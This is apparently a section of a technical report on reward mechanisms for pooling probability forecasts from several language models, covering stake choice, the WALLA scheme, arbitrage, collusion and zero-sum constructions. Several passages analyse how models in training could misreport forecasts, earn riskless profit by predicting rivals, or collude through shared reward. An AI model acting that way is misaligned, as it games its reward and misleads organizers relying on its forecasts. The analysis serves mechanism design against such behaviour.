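Stated confidence can be a poor weight even when models aren't misreporting it strategically. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that a Ministral model debating copies of itself on hard arithmetic problems gave a mean confidence of 98.1 out of 100 while getting 14.4% of the answers right. In more than half of the Ministral teams, every copy stated the same number, so weighting their answers by confidence would be the same as counting them equally.

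### Why a chosen stake is all or nothing

If the model chooses its stake itself, the forecast is safe, because honesty is optimal under the weighted-score mechanism for any positive stake. The trouble is with the stake. Let m be the model's stake and b the total stake of its rivals. Let a be b times the amount by which the model expects to outscore its rivals' stake-weighted average. The sum of two-way bets from the worked example then becomes

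expected reward = am/(m + b).

Neither a nor b depends on the stake m, and the fraction m/(m + b) keeps rising as m grows. The model should therefore stake as much as the rules allow if a is positive and nothing if a is negative. In the worked example, the model at 0.8 faces rivals with a total stake of 2, and a is 0.34. It expects 0.113 from a stake of 1, 0.17 from 2, 0.283 from 10 and 0.333 from 100. Each further unit adds a smaller but still positive amount. Lambert and colleagues note that a player's expected payoff always moves in one direction as the wager grows, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the best stake can only signal yes or no.

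Under fixed beliefs, the stake reveals even less. By the reasoning behind the participation guarantee, a is positive for every honest model that disagrees with at least one rival, so all three models in the example would stake the maximum and the organizer would learn nothing from their stakes. A model has a reason to stake zero only if it thinks its rivals may know something it does not, which fixed beliefs rule out.

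A flat fee of c per unit staked would give the model a reason to limit its stake. If it expects to outscore its rivals' average by A, and A is larger than c, its best stake is b(√(A/c) − 1), where b is the amount its rivals have staked. The model therefore doubles its stake when its rivals double theirs, even though its advantage hasn't changed.

The language models tested in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) spread their bets instead of betting all or nothing, and their larger bets were more often right. Three models predicted whether six others would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly, and bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction at even odds. The prompt told them to maximize their final balance. They started with a million units and made 150 predictions per round, so a risk-neutral bettor would have put the maximum on its ten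 surest predictions in the first round and next to nothing on the rest. The models' predictions were right 74% of the time when they bet up to 1,000 units, and 168 of the 170 predictions with bets of at least 40,000 were right. This was a small pilot with nine betting runs, and Todasco prompted the models without training them on the payoff. Such training should push stakes towards the extremes, because the payoff rewards extreme bets.

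### A charge that grows with the stake

Luo and colleagues change the payoff so that a moderate stake is optimal. In their scheme, which they call WALLA, model i chooses a stake wᵢ and receives

wᵢ(sᵢ − Lᵢ − cwᵢ).

Here sᵢ is the model's score, Lᵢ is a leave-one-out baseline and c is a positive constant that the organizer sets. The model cannot influence Lᵢ, so an honest forecast is best for any positive stake. This holds even if the model would revise its beliefs after seeing the other reports. In that case, the weighted-score mechanism can create a small bias, because the rivals' stakes may be evidence about the outcome.

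The best stake takes one line to derive. Let Aᵢ be the model's expected advantage, the expected value of sᵢ − Lᵢ. Its expected reward is Aᵢwᵢ − cwᵢ², with slope Aᵢ − 2cwᵢ, which is zero at

wᵢ = Aᵢ/(2c).

If Aᵢ is zero or negative, the best stake is zero, so a model that expects rivals to outscore it can stay out without losing anything. If Aᵢ is positive, the model expects to earn Aᵢ²/(4c) at the best stake. A model should still forecast honestly if it has chosen its stake badly, and there is a well-defined best stake even when its forecast is bad.

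The baseline can be either the stake-weighted average of the rivals' scores, which preserves normality, or the score of their average forecast, which prevents arbitrage but loses normality.

With c = 0.5, the best stake equals the expected advantage. If the models at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 have fixed beliefs and correctly anticipate one another, their stakes under the first baseline settle at about 0.21, 0.07 and 0.20. The stake is therefore an honest report of how far a model expects to beat its rivals, not of how sure it is about the event, so a model that reports 99% should stake nothing if its rivals all report 99% too.

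### Where the zero sum goes

The worked example showed that a leave-one-out average unbalances the rewards when stakes are unequal. To measure the imbalance under the first baseline, let W be the sum of the stakes and s̄ the stake-weighted average of all the scores, including model i's. Then

sᵢ − Lᵢ = [W/(W − wᵢ)](sᵢ − s̄).

The multiplier in brackets is larger for a model with a larger stake, so the stake-weighted gaps no longer cancel. With the charge included, the total paid out is

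Σ wᵢ²(sᵢ − Lᵢ)/W − c Σ wᵢ².

The first sum is positive when the large stakes win and negative when they lose. The second always goes to the organizer.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, sᵢ − Lᵢ is at most 1 and the total is at most (1/W − c) Σ wᵢ². The organizer therefore never pays in once the total stake reaches 1/c. Below that, let w be the largest single stake. The sum of squared stakes is at most wW and at least w², so the deficit is at most w − cw², which peaks at 1/(4c), or 0.5 when c = 0.5. This limit doesn't depend on the number of models or on how much they stake. With c = 0.5, the deficit comes close to the limit when one model stakes 1 and scores 1 while rivals that staked next to nothing score 0, because the winner is owed 0.5 and the rivals have almost nothing to lose. The organizer can lower the limit by raising c, but then all the models stake less. In the three-model example,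 the charge more than covers the imbalance, and the organizer keeps about 0.04 if the event happens and 0.05 if it does not.

### What happened when models learned to stake

Luo and colleagues tested the scheme on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two models specialized in medicine, Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models unchanged and trained a small separate network for each one to produce a stake from the model's last hidden layer. A model's own reward and stake are enough to calculate its realized advantage, and from that the stake that would have been best in hindsight, so training doesn't require any rival's forecast.

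In some tests, several copies of one model answered the same question and only one copy, chosen at random, received a relevant document. In others, four different models answered without documents, so the networks had to learn which model was good at what. The remaining tests combined the two setups, and in half of them a second model received an irrelevant document as a distraction.

The natural comparison is stacking, in which one central network takes the hidden layers of all the models as input and learns how to weight their forecasts. No participant in a decentralized scheme would have all that information. The table also includes a plain average and SelfCertainty, which weights each forecast by how far it is from uniform. Computing the weight this way removes the incentive to forecast honestly.

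| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Plain average | SelfCertainty | Learned stakes | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical), four copies of Aloe, one with the abstract | 71.7 | 79.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams), four different models | 76.5 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), four different models | 85.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), stakes learned on MMLU | 87.4 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
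| PubMedQA, four different models, one with the abstract | 76.5 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| The same, with an irrelevant abstract for another model | 74.6 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 |

The learned stakes beat the plain average in every row and came within 0.3 to 3.2 points of stacking. But Gemma 2 alone scored slightly higher than the pool on MMLU (87.2%) and ARC-Challenge (90.4%). With a single relevant abstract among four different models, the learned stakes reached 82.1%, while PackLLM, a simple method that gives more weight to models that assign the input text a higher probability, reached 83.6%. PackLLM fell to 77.0% and lost its lead when an irrelevant abstract was present.

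The scheme did worst on BayesX, a synthetic forecasting task that Luo and colleagues built so that good evidence often moves a forecast towards 50%. SelfCertainty fails badly here because it gives the informed copy the lowest weight. The learned stakes always gave the informed copy the highest weight, but the pooled forecast's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct probability was still 0.022 with four copies, 0.059 with eight and 0.126 with twelve. Stacking's divergence rose only from 0.013 to 0.018. The learned stakes' growing error must therefore come from the uninformed copies, whose small stakes add up as their number grows.

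The training method probably contributes to this. Each network learns to predict the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which is never negative. If a model beats the baseline by 0.3 half the time and loses by 0.3 the other half, its expected advantage is zero and so is its best stake. But with c = 0.5 the hindsight stakes are 0.3 and 0, and a network trained on squared error learns to stake their average, 0.15. Luo and colleagues say that their training objective pushes stakes towards zero less strongly than it might, and they see keeping models participating as a benefit of this. The average rewards suggest that the models did overstake. On MMLU all four were negative, two by more than their margin of error, although any model could have earned zero by staking nothing.

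Overconfident forecasts also lead to stakes that are too high. When all the models first learned to calibrate their forecasts, accuracy in the last two rows of the table rose to 86.2% and 87.2%. Both figures are better than stacking's, but Luo and colleagues report no calibrated version of stacking for comparison.

These experiments don't test honesty, because the forecasts came from frozen models, which could not have learned to misreport. They do support the claim that a model's hidden state contains enough information to predict when that model is likely to beat the others.

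### Putting the zero sum back

The rewards could still be zero-sum if the organizer passed its surplus or deficit on to the models, as long as no model could change its share by changing its own forecast or stake. The following construction does this for three models. It was derived for this report and is not a published mechanism.

Place the models in a circle, so that model 1 is followed by 2, 2 by 3 and 3 by 1. Compare each model only with the next one:

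πᵢ = wᵢ(sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁) − cwᵢ².

This is Luo and colleagues' reward with the next model's score as the baseline. Model i then receives πᵢ − πᵢ₊₁. Each π appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the payments add up to zero in every outcome. Model i can't change the subtracted term, πᵢ₊₁, because it depends only on the other two models' forecasts and the next model's stake. An honest forecast therefore remains optimal whenever wᵢ is positive, and the best stake is still the expected advantage, now over the next model, divided by 2c.

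With fixed beliefs and the Brier score, the expected advantage is the squared distance to the next forecast. For forecasts of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, with c = 0.5 and each model anticipating the next one's report, this gives:

| Forecast | Stake | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment by the model's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.09 | +0.006 | −0.032 | −0.002 |
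| 0.5 | 0.04 | +0.153 | −0.113 | +0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.159 | +0.145 | +0.054 |

The table shows two of the drawbacks. The model at 0.8 has a small expected loss even though it does everything right, so the participation guarantee fails. Staking nothing would not let it opt out, because it would still have to fund the next model's π. And the model at 0.5 can lose 0.113 after staking only 0.04, so a model's own stake no longer limits its losses. Normality also fails, because if the model at 0.3 moved to 0.8, the model at 0.8 would receive 0.01 more in expectation, since the rival whose π it has to fund would do worse.

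All of this would matter to human bettors, who stay away if they expect to lose and want to know their maximum loss before they play. A model in training can't leave, and the developer can rescale its losses. A model acting alone also can't exploit the failure of normality, because its report has no effect on its rivals' scores. The remaining problem in training is noise. The model at 0.5 receives +0.153 or −0.113, but its own forecast and stake account for only +0.009 or −0.007 of that. The rest comes from a bet between the other two models, so a learning algorithm would need more examples to detect the effect of the model's own choices.

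Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) already used this accounting trick in a working paper on product reviews. They scored each reviewer on how well their report predicted another reviewer's, and charged the payment to someone other than the reviewer being predicted. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) give the general formula in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Each reviewer receives their own score minus the score of another reviewer whose result they cannot affect, which requires at least three people. The paper credits earlier economists, including Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser in 1990, with building budget-balanced payments from proper scores. Its scheme has no stakes and no observable outcome, and without an observable outcome honesty is only an equilibrium. But it has the same participation problem, because a reviewer with less precise information than the others expects to lose.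 The paper suggests collecting a deposit in advance, and notes that where the payments are only points, the system can change a balance without anyone's consent.

A deficit in training rewards costs a developer no money, so the developer could use Luo and colleagues' reward as it stands. Separate companies competing for a fixed pot do need rewards that sum to exactly zero, and they can choose not to take part.

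A symmetric version of the construction suits that case better. Let πᵢ compare model i's score with the plain average of all its rivals' scores, and pay each model its own π minus the average of its rivals' π. The payments again add up to zero, now for any number of models from two upwards. Model i's stake appears in no rival's π, so its best stake is still its expected advantage divided by 2c. Its score does appear there, as part of the rivals' baselines, but a better score lowers their π and so raises its own payment. That only strengthens the case for honesty. (The average has to be unweighted, because otherwise a model could affect its rivals' π through its stake.)

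With fixed beliefs, the symmetric version also restores the participation guarantee. Under model i's beliefs, no forecast has a higher expected score than its own, so no rival has a larger expected advantage over the rest of the group. An advantage of A yields an expected π of at most A²/(4c), which model i reaches by choosing its best stake. Its expected π is therefore at least as large as any rival's, so its expected payment, which depends on that difference, can't be negative. In the example, the stakes become 0.17, 0.065 and 0.145, and the payments if the event happens are +0.072, +0.008 and −0.081. The expected payments, each calculated under the model's own beliefs, are 0.034, 0.020 and 0.036.

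Normality still fails in some cases. With three models, one benefits when a second improves if the third has staked more than twice as much as the other two together. A model can also still lose more than its stake. But no model has a reason to stake more than 1/(2c), and if the organizer makes that the maximum, no loss can exceed 1/c, so a deposit of 1/c would cover any loss. Entering under several names changes the averages, so the scheme is not sybilproof, and the organizer would have to check who is behind each entry.

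The restored guarantee is also weakest where stakes are most useful. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the copies without a document learned to stake close to nothing, which amounts to treating another copy as better informed. A model with fixed beliefs would never do that. Under the symmetric version, a model that did would stake zero, but its share of the informed model's profit would still come out of its own reward, so it would do better not to enter.

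## Riskless profit and collusion when models disagree

Arbitrage is a report that yields a profit in at least one outcome and a loss in none. The weighted-score mechanism allows it whenever a model's rivals disagree. In the worked example, three models forecast 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 with stakes of 2, 1 and 1. The stake-weighted average of the first and third forecasts is 0.633. If the second model reports 0.633 instead of 0.5, it makes a profit of 0.042 whether or not the event happens.

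The middle model's profit comes from its two-way bets with the other models. When it reports 0.633, it buys a sixth of a contract from the model at 0.3, at a price of 0.467 per contract, and sells a sixth of a contract to the model at 0.8, at a price of 0.717 per contract. The two trades leave it with no position on the event, and it keeps the price difference of 0.25 per contract.

The general proof uses the convexity of squared error. Let p̄ be the stake-weighted average of the rivals' forecasts, and let V be their stake-weighted variance. Then in either outcome x,

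[the rivals' average squared error] = (p̄ − x)² + V.

A model that reports p̄ has a squared error of (p̄ − x)², which is lower than its rivals' average squared error by V in both outcomes. Its reward is mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M)V. In the example, V is 0.056 and mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M) is 0.75, which gives the reward of 0.042. With a single rival, V is zero and arbitrage is impossible, because any report that differs from the rival's scores worse than the rival's in one of the outcomes.

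A model can make a riskless profit without reporting the average exactly. A higher forecast raises its score if the event happens and lowers it if the event doesn't, so there is a lowest report that breaks even if the event happens and a highest report that breaks even if it doesn't. Any report between these two makes a profit in both outcomes. In the example, the interval runs from 1 − √0.19 = 0.564 to √0.457 = 0.676. Chen and colleagues show that every smooth strictly proper score has such an interval. The profit is the same in both outcomes when G′(p), the slope of the expected-score curve at the model's report p, equals the stake-weighted average of the rivals' slopes. This makes p the ordinary weighted average of the rivals' forecasts under the Brier score, and their weighted average in log-odds under the logarithmic score, which is 0.655 in the example.

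This doesn't contradict truthfulness, which concerns only the expected reward. The middle model's expected reward, under its own belief of 50%, is 0.055 for an honest report and 0.042 for reporting the average, so honesty is still better. But an honest report loses 0.045 if the event happens, while reporting the average never loses, so a risk-averse model might well choose the average.

Chen and colleagues also point out that in a one-shot contest nobody can see the rivals' reports in time to exploit them. This is less reassuring in training, where the same models compete on thousands of questions and copies of one base model may be able to predict each other's answers quite well. A model that can predict its rivals' forecasts to within a few points gets a positive reward by reporting their average, even if it has no information about the event.

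If the event's true chance is r, a model that knows r and reports it beats its rivals' average score by V + (p̄ − r)² in expectation, while a model that only reports its rivals' average forecast beats it by V. If r is 0.5 in the example, the averager earns about three-quarters of what a perfectly informed model would expect. A positive average reward is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything about the events. This also applies to peer scores on Metaculus, where a bot that could guess its rivals' average forecast would score above zero on every question where they disagree.

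### Why the profit is hard to remove

A different formula would help only if it gave up something else. Chen and colleagues prove that a scheme allows arbitrage whenever a model's rivals disagree if it meets three conditions:

- Each model's reward changes continuously with its own report.
- If all the models report the same forecast, none of them loses in either outcome.
- The scheme is normal, in the strict sense that a model's expected reward falls whenever a rival with a different forecast switches to the model's own belief.

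The theorem doesn't assume that the scheme is truthful or that it balances its budget.

Pick one model, and suppose that it believes q and reports q while its rivals disagree with one another. Now switch the rivals' reports to q one at a time. By normality, each switch away from a different forecast lowers the model's expected reward. At the end everyone reports q, and by the second condition the model's reward is at least zero. Its expected reward must therefore have been positive at the start. Writing R(q, x) for the reward in outcome x, with the rivals back at their original reports,

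qR(q, 1) + (1 − q)R(q, 0) > 0 for every q between 0 and 1.

Setting q = 1 shows that R(1, 1) is positive, and setting q = 0 shows that R(0, 0) is positive. If R(1, 0) is also positive, a report of 1 profits in both outcomes, and if R(0, 1) is positive, a report of 0 does. Otherwise R(q, 1) − R(q, 0) is negative at q = 0 and positive at q = 1, so by continuity it is zero at some report in between. The two rewards are equal at that report, and both are positive because their weighted average is. That report therefore earns a riskless profit, and by continuity so do nearby reports.

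Normality is the best candidate for an organizer to drop in order to rule out arbitrage. Continuity is hard to object to. An entry fee would break the second condition, and a fee of 0.05 per model would turn the middle model's riskless gain of 0.042 into a small loss. But a model that agreed with all the others would then lose 0.05, so the participation guarantee would fail. Chen and colleagues note that any anonymous, weakly budget-balanced scheme with a participation guarantee must give every model exactly zero when all forecasts and stakes are the same. Lambert and colleagues include normality among the axioms that single out the weighted-score mechanism, so no scheme can satisfy all of those axioms and rule out arbitrage.

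### Scoring each model against a pooled forecast

Arbitrage exists because the rivals' average score is worse than the score of their average forecast. The remedy is to compare each model with the average forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that a smooth scheme is truthful, has a participation guarantee and rules out arbitrage exactly when every reward has the form

cᵢ[s(pᵢ, x) − s(p̄ᵢ, x)],

where the positive factor cᵢ and the reference forecast p̄ᵢ may depend on the stakes and on the rivals' reports but not on the model's own report. Each model faces a single opponent, as in the two-model case.

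Their no-arbitrage wagering mechanisms keep the weighted-score factor mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/M) and use a pooled forecast of the rivals as the reference. This amounts to subtracting from each model's weighted-score reward whatever an arbitrageur reporting the pooled forecast would have earned in its place. With the Brier score and the stake-weighted average, the worked example becomes:

| Forecast | Stake | Rivals' pooled forecast | Amount subtracted | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not | Expected reward by the model's own belief |
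|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.010 | +0.320 | −0.480 | +0.160 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.633 | 0.042 | −0.087 | +0.113 | +0.013 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.015 | −0.300 | +0.300 | +0.120 |
| Total | 4 | | 0.067 | −0.067 | −0.067 | +0.293 |

The organizer keeps 0.067 in either outcome, so the scheme is only weakly budget-balanced. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage because the organizer earns a guaranteed profit from the models' disagreement while each model still expects to gain. The organizer can also choose when to collect by changing the pooling method. With one alternative, it keeps nothing if every forecast turns out to be on the right side of 50%. The versions that treat the two outcomes symmetrically are also sybilproof, at least in the sense that no model can raise its expected reward by splitting its stake.

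Normality fails, as the theorem says it must. Chen and colleagues give the example of three models with equal stakes that forecast 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The pooled forecast of the outer two is 0.4, so the middle model receives nothing. If the model at 0.1 switches to 0.4, the pooled forecast moves to 0.55, and the middle model now expects to gain 0.015 per unit staked. A rival has adopted exactly the forecast it considers correct, and it is better off. (Luo and colleagues face the same trade-off in choosing their baseline.)

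An organizer can also get an exact zero sum without arbitrage by treating the models unequally. The organizer places any number of models in a fixed circle and rewards each with its own score minus the next model's. The rewards sum to zero, as in the earlier circle of three models with chosen stakes. They also have the required form, with the next model's forecast as the reference, so the scheme is truthful, prevents arbitrage and guarantees participation. However, it gives up anonymity as well as normality, because a model's reward depends on its place in the circle and on only one rival's score.

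### What colluding models gain

The middle model's riskless profit came from the disagreement between the models at 0.8 and 0.3, and those two could collect it themselves. If both report their stake-weighted average of 0.633, and the middle model honestly reports 0.5, their combined reward rises from +0.045 to +0.087 if the event happens, and from −0.155 to −0.113 if it does not. They gain 0.042 either way, and the middle model loses the same amount. Its rewards are now −0.087 if the event happens and +0.113 if it does not, the same as in the table above, but the colluders get the money instead of the organizer.

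Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, also call this arbitrage. Unlike a lone arbitrageur, colluders can still lose, but in every outcome they receive more in total than they would have by reporting honestly. For a yes-or-no event, Chun and Shachter show that any group whose members disagree can do this under any strictly proper score by submitting one common report. The result also holds for the weighted-score mechanism, where the group's gain equals its gain under the plain score multiplied by outsiders' share of the total stake. A group that includes everyone therefore gains nothing. In a large contest with equal stakes, the total gain is largest when the colluders hold half of the total stake.

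The colluders have to share the proceeds. In the example, if the event happens, the common report lowers the reward of the model at 0.8 by about 0.27 and raises the reward of the model at 0.3 by about 0.31, so the second has to compensate the first. An intermediary could arrange this without the forecasters' knowledge. Chun and Shachter imagine a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each forecaster what an honest report would have earned, submits the average for all of them and keeps the difference. In training, two copies of a model that learn from their combined reward need no agreement or side payment, because only the total affects what they learn.

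When forecasters collude, the organizer mostly loses information. The colluders appear to agree when they don't, and the organizer can no longer tell from their scores which of them forecasts better. With the Brier score, though, the stake-weighted average of all the forecasts doesn't change, so an organizer who uses only that average loses nothing.

Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the weighted-score mechanism is "group strategyproof", meaning that a group maximizes its expected total only if every member reports honestly. This is true of a group whose members share one belief, as long as somebody remains outside it. The group's expected total then rises with each member's expected score, which is highest when that member reports the shared belief. If the members disagree, they have no single expected total to maximize. When one model believes 0.8 and the other 0.3, each expects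 the highest total if both report its own belief. But both prefer a common report of 0.633 to honesty, because it earns the pair more in every outcome.

### Rewards that collusion cannot improve

Chun and Shachter thought it "unlikely" that any strictly truthful scheme could prevent this kind of collusion. In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) gave one that does, provided all reports stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. It is not very practical. With five models and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, the largest payments could be around 10¹³ units, and scaling them down would leave almost no incentive wherever the average forecast is near 50%.

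Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, then found a scheme that needs no such restriction. For n models and a yes-or-no event, with the Brier score and no stakes, model i receives, up to scale and a constant,

s(pᵢ, x) − (n − 1)²s(p̄ᵢ, x) + β · [the average probability its rivals gave to what happened],

where p̄ᵢ is the plain average of the rivals' forecasts and β is either negative or at least 2(n − 1)². Honesty is optimal because only the first term depends on the model's own report.

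The odd-looking factor (n − 1)² makes the squares combine. Let S be the sum of all n forecasts. Apart from a constant, the first two terms equal

(nx − S)[(n − 2)x − S + 2pᵢ].

The first factor is the same for every model, so a coalition's total reward depends on its members' forecasts only through their sum. The models at 0.8 and 0.3 receive the same total if they both report 0.55. The term with β keeps them from profiting by changing the sum, because it ensures that any change that raises the coalition's total in one outcome lowers it in the other.

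These rewards can be zero-sum only with two models. In that case, setting β = 0 makes them the difference between the two scores, which is zero-sum and leaves colluders nothing to gain. With three models, the rewards add up to (3 − S)² + βS, apart from a constant, if the event happens. If β is negative, this total falls steadily as the forecasts rise, so no constant can bring it to zero for every set of reports. The same is true with more models, because Neyman and Roughgarden prove that a coalition's total always moves in one direction as the sum of its forecasts rises, and the whole group counts as a coalition. An organizer could avoid ever paying in by charging a large enough entry fee, but then some models would expect to lose by taking part.

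They also have a weakness that the weighted-score mechanism does not. Suppose three models all believe 50%. If all of them report 100% instead, each expects to receive 0.75 more. Neyman and Roughgarden call this "expected arbitrage", because the group expects to gain given its members' beliefs but does not gain in every outcome. They ask whether any strictly truthful scheme prevents it.

Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes doing so with a random draw. After the models report, the organizer either pairs them at random or arranges them in a random ring, and each receives its own score minus that of its partner or neighbour. The rewards are zero-sum and honest reporting is optimal. But the proofs cover only colluders whom the draw puts together, and colluders have to choose their reports before the draw. Averaged over all possible rings,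 each model receives its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores, which is Kilgour and Gerchak's rule. If the models at 0.8 and 0.3 both report 0.55, their combined reward still rises by 0.0625 on average, whether or not the event happens.

With three models, it is better to fix the ring in advance. Model 1 receives s(p₁, x) − s(p₂, x), model 2 receives s(p₂, x) − s(p₃, x) and model 3 receives s(p₃, x) − s(p₁, x). If models 1 and 2 collude, the s(p₂, x) terms cancel and their total reward is s(p₁, x) − s(p₃, x). Changing p₁ can raise this total in one outcome only by lowering it in the other, and model 1 expects any change from its honest report to lower it. The same holds for the other two pairs, and the three rewards always sum to zero. So a strictly truthful, zero-sum scheme can be free of both kinds of collusive gain. But it doesn't make colluders honest, because the total for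 models 1 and 2 is the same whatever model 2 reports.

The ring fails with four models because models 1 and 3 are no longer neighbours and gain by averaging their forecasts. No other scheme that builds its rewards by adding and subtracting fixed multiples of the models' scores can do better. Because rewards sum to zero, the other models together receive the negative of model k's reward. If that reward depended on two rivals' scores, there would be reports from which those two could move to lower it in both outcomes, and the models other than k would gain as a group. Each model's reward can therefore depend on at most one rival's score, which allows at most n links between models. But two models with no link between them can always gain by averaging, so all n(n − 1)/2 pairs need a link, which is possible only if n is 3 or less. A more intricate formula might still work for four or more models.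 Freeman and colleagues suggested that adding budget balance as a condition might lead to an impossibility proof, and Neyman and Roughgarden's scheme leaves that question open.

Weak truthfulness is much easier to combine with zero-sum rewards. Freeman and colleagues prove that if each model's reward depends only on its own report, through a single weakly truthful score, collusion is useless if and only if the score offers at most two bets. One such score, used in Lambert and colleagues' coin-flip variant, depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. The weighted-score formula gives a coalition only a fraction of what it would gain under the underlying score, so a coalition still gains nothing when the formula uses this score. The resulting rewards are zero-sum and safe from collusion for any number of models, but they give the models no reason to report their exact beliefs.

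## What truthful zero-sum rewards rule out: full betting, privacy and a single prize

Truthful zero-sum rewards leave other problems open besides arbitrage and collusion. An organizer may also want models to bet as much as they are willing to, keep their forecasts hidden from rivals, or compete for a single prize. Each of these goals conflicts with keeping the rewards truthful or keeping them zero-sum.

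### Full betting

In the worked example, three models forecast 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 with stakes of 2, 1 and 1. Under the weighted-score mechanism, the first can lose at most 0.47 and the third at most 0.285, and both could expect to gain by betting more. If the first also buys 1.5 contracts from the third at 0.55 apiece, each expects to gain a further 0.375 by its own forecast, and neither can lose more than its stake in total. That is more than twice what either expects to gain from the mechanism alone.

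A scheme bets fully, or is Pareto optimal, if no further bet within the stakes would benefit one model, by its own forecast, without hurting another. *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* (Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, 2017) shows that this happens exactly when one model's forecast acts as a dividing line. Models with higher forecasts risk their whole stake on the event, those with lower forecasts risk their whole stake against it, and only models at the line can keep back any of their stake.

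They prove that no scheme with full betting can also be weakly truthful, be weakly budget-balanced and have a participation guarantee. To see why, suppose models A and B forecast probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 for an event, and each stakes 1. If A's forecast were the dividing line, B would have to risk its whole stake on the event, and would need a payout of at least 1/0.3 = 3.33 if the event happens to accept that bet. The pot holds only 2, so the dividing line must be at B's forecast, and A risks its whole stake against the event.

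A loses its whole stake of 1 if the event happens, so its payout if the event does not happen must be the same for every forecast below 0.3. Otherwise, A would pick the forecast with the largest payout, whatever it believed. A model that believed 0.299 would also get this payout and must not expect to lose, so the payout must be at least about 1/0.7 = 1.43. B therefore pays A at least 0.43 if the event does not happen, and wins at most A's stake of 1 if it does. Since B believes the probability is 0.3, it expects to gain nothing on average.

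If B reports 0.2 instead, the same reasoning shows that it loses at least 0.25 if the event does not happen. A model that really believed 20% must not expect to lose from this report, and it can win at most 1, so it must gain exactly 1 if the event happens and lose exactly 0.25 if it does not. Under B's true belief of 30%, the expected gain from this report is 0.125, so B does better by lying, which contradicts truthfulness. The general proof uses the same idea for any number of models, with forecasts so low that the pot is too small to compensate anyone for risking a whole stake on the event.

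If honesty must be strictly best, A's position already shows the problem. A proper score rewards an exact forecast by giving a little more reward in one outcome in exchange for a little less in the other. A model that already loses its whole stake in one outcome can't give up any more there, so the score can't make that exchange.

Any three of the four properties are compatible. The weighted-score mechanism gives up full betting. An organizer who sells unlimited contracts for and against the event at a fixed price gives up budget balance. An organizer who confiscates every stake gives up the participation guarantee but technically satisfies full betting, because nobody has anything left to bet.

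When stakes come from real budgets, forecasters can also gain by misreporting if part of their stake is never at risk. Freeman and colleagues consider four forecasters with beliefs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, each with a budget of 1. Under the weighted-score mechanism with the Brier score, the forecaster at 0.7 can never lose more than 49% of its stake, so it can declare a stake of 2.04 without risking more than its budget. This raises its expected gain from 0.16 to 0.26. If it also reports 0.6, its maximum loss falls to 36%, so it can declare 2.78 and expect to gain 0.30. The mechanism is truthful for any given stake, but a more moderate forecast lets the forecaster declare a larger one.

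### An auction that bets nearly everything

Freeman and colleagues designed the double clinching auction to get close to full betting without losing the other three properties. The organizer sells equal numbers of two contracts, one that pays 1 if the event happens and one that pays 1 if it does not. A model that forecasts p bids p for the first and 1 − p for the second, with its stake as its budget.

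Each contract has its own auction, in which the price rises from zero. A model secures, or "clinches", contracts at the current price whenever its rivals' remaining demand is too small to use up the supply. For a given supply, its forecast therefore determines when it stops buying but not the price of what it has already bought. The organizer sets the highest supply that still lets every pair of contracts bring in at least the 1 it must pay out. Most of the proof of truthfulness shows that no model can profit by changing this supply.

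The auction is only weakly truthful, but every lie does strictly worse than the truth against some rival forecasts. A model that is unsure enough about its rivals therefore has a reason to be honest. The auction needs at least four models, and with three it makes no bets.

Freeman and colleagues compared the auction with three other schemes, using forecasts of 1,643 American football games from an online contest with 64 to 1,574 entrants per game. The contest had no stakes, so they simulated stakes that were either all equal or distributed very unequally, as wealth is. The last two columns below show averages per game with unequal stakes, in units of the average stake.

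| Scheme | Share of stakes at risk, equal stakes | Share at risk, unequal stakes | Organizer's profit | Forecasters' total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parimutuel consensus mechanism | 97% | 94% | 0 | 200.1 |
| Double clinching auction | 97% | 80% | 28.4 | 152.1 |
| No-arbitrage mechanism | 21% | 20% | 25.8 | 27.9 |
| Weighted-score mechanism | 17% | 16% | 0 | 53.7 |

With only five forecasters, the auction still put about twice as much at risk as the weighted-score mechanism. Its rewards don't sum exactly to zero, as the organizer's profit shows. (The comparison table in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* lists it as strictly balanced, which seems to be a mistake.)

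### Betting everything and giving up honesty

The parimutuel consensus mechanism gives up truthfulness instead. It finds a single price at which the bets for and against the event balance. Models with forecasts above the price bet their whole stakes on the event, those with forecasts below it bet theirs against, and any model whose forecast equals the price bets whatever is needed to balance the two sides.

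In the worked example the price is 0.5. The model at 0.8 wins or loses 2, and each of the others wins or loses 1. By the models' own forecasts, their expected gains are 1.2, 0 and 0.4, compared with 0.17, 0.055 and 0.135 under the weighted-score mechanism. The middle model's expected gain is 0 because its forecast equals the price. If it reports 0.6 instead, the price rises to 0.6 and the mechanism bets a third of the model's stake against the event. By the model's true forecast of 0.5, that bet has an expected gain of 0.083.

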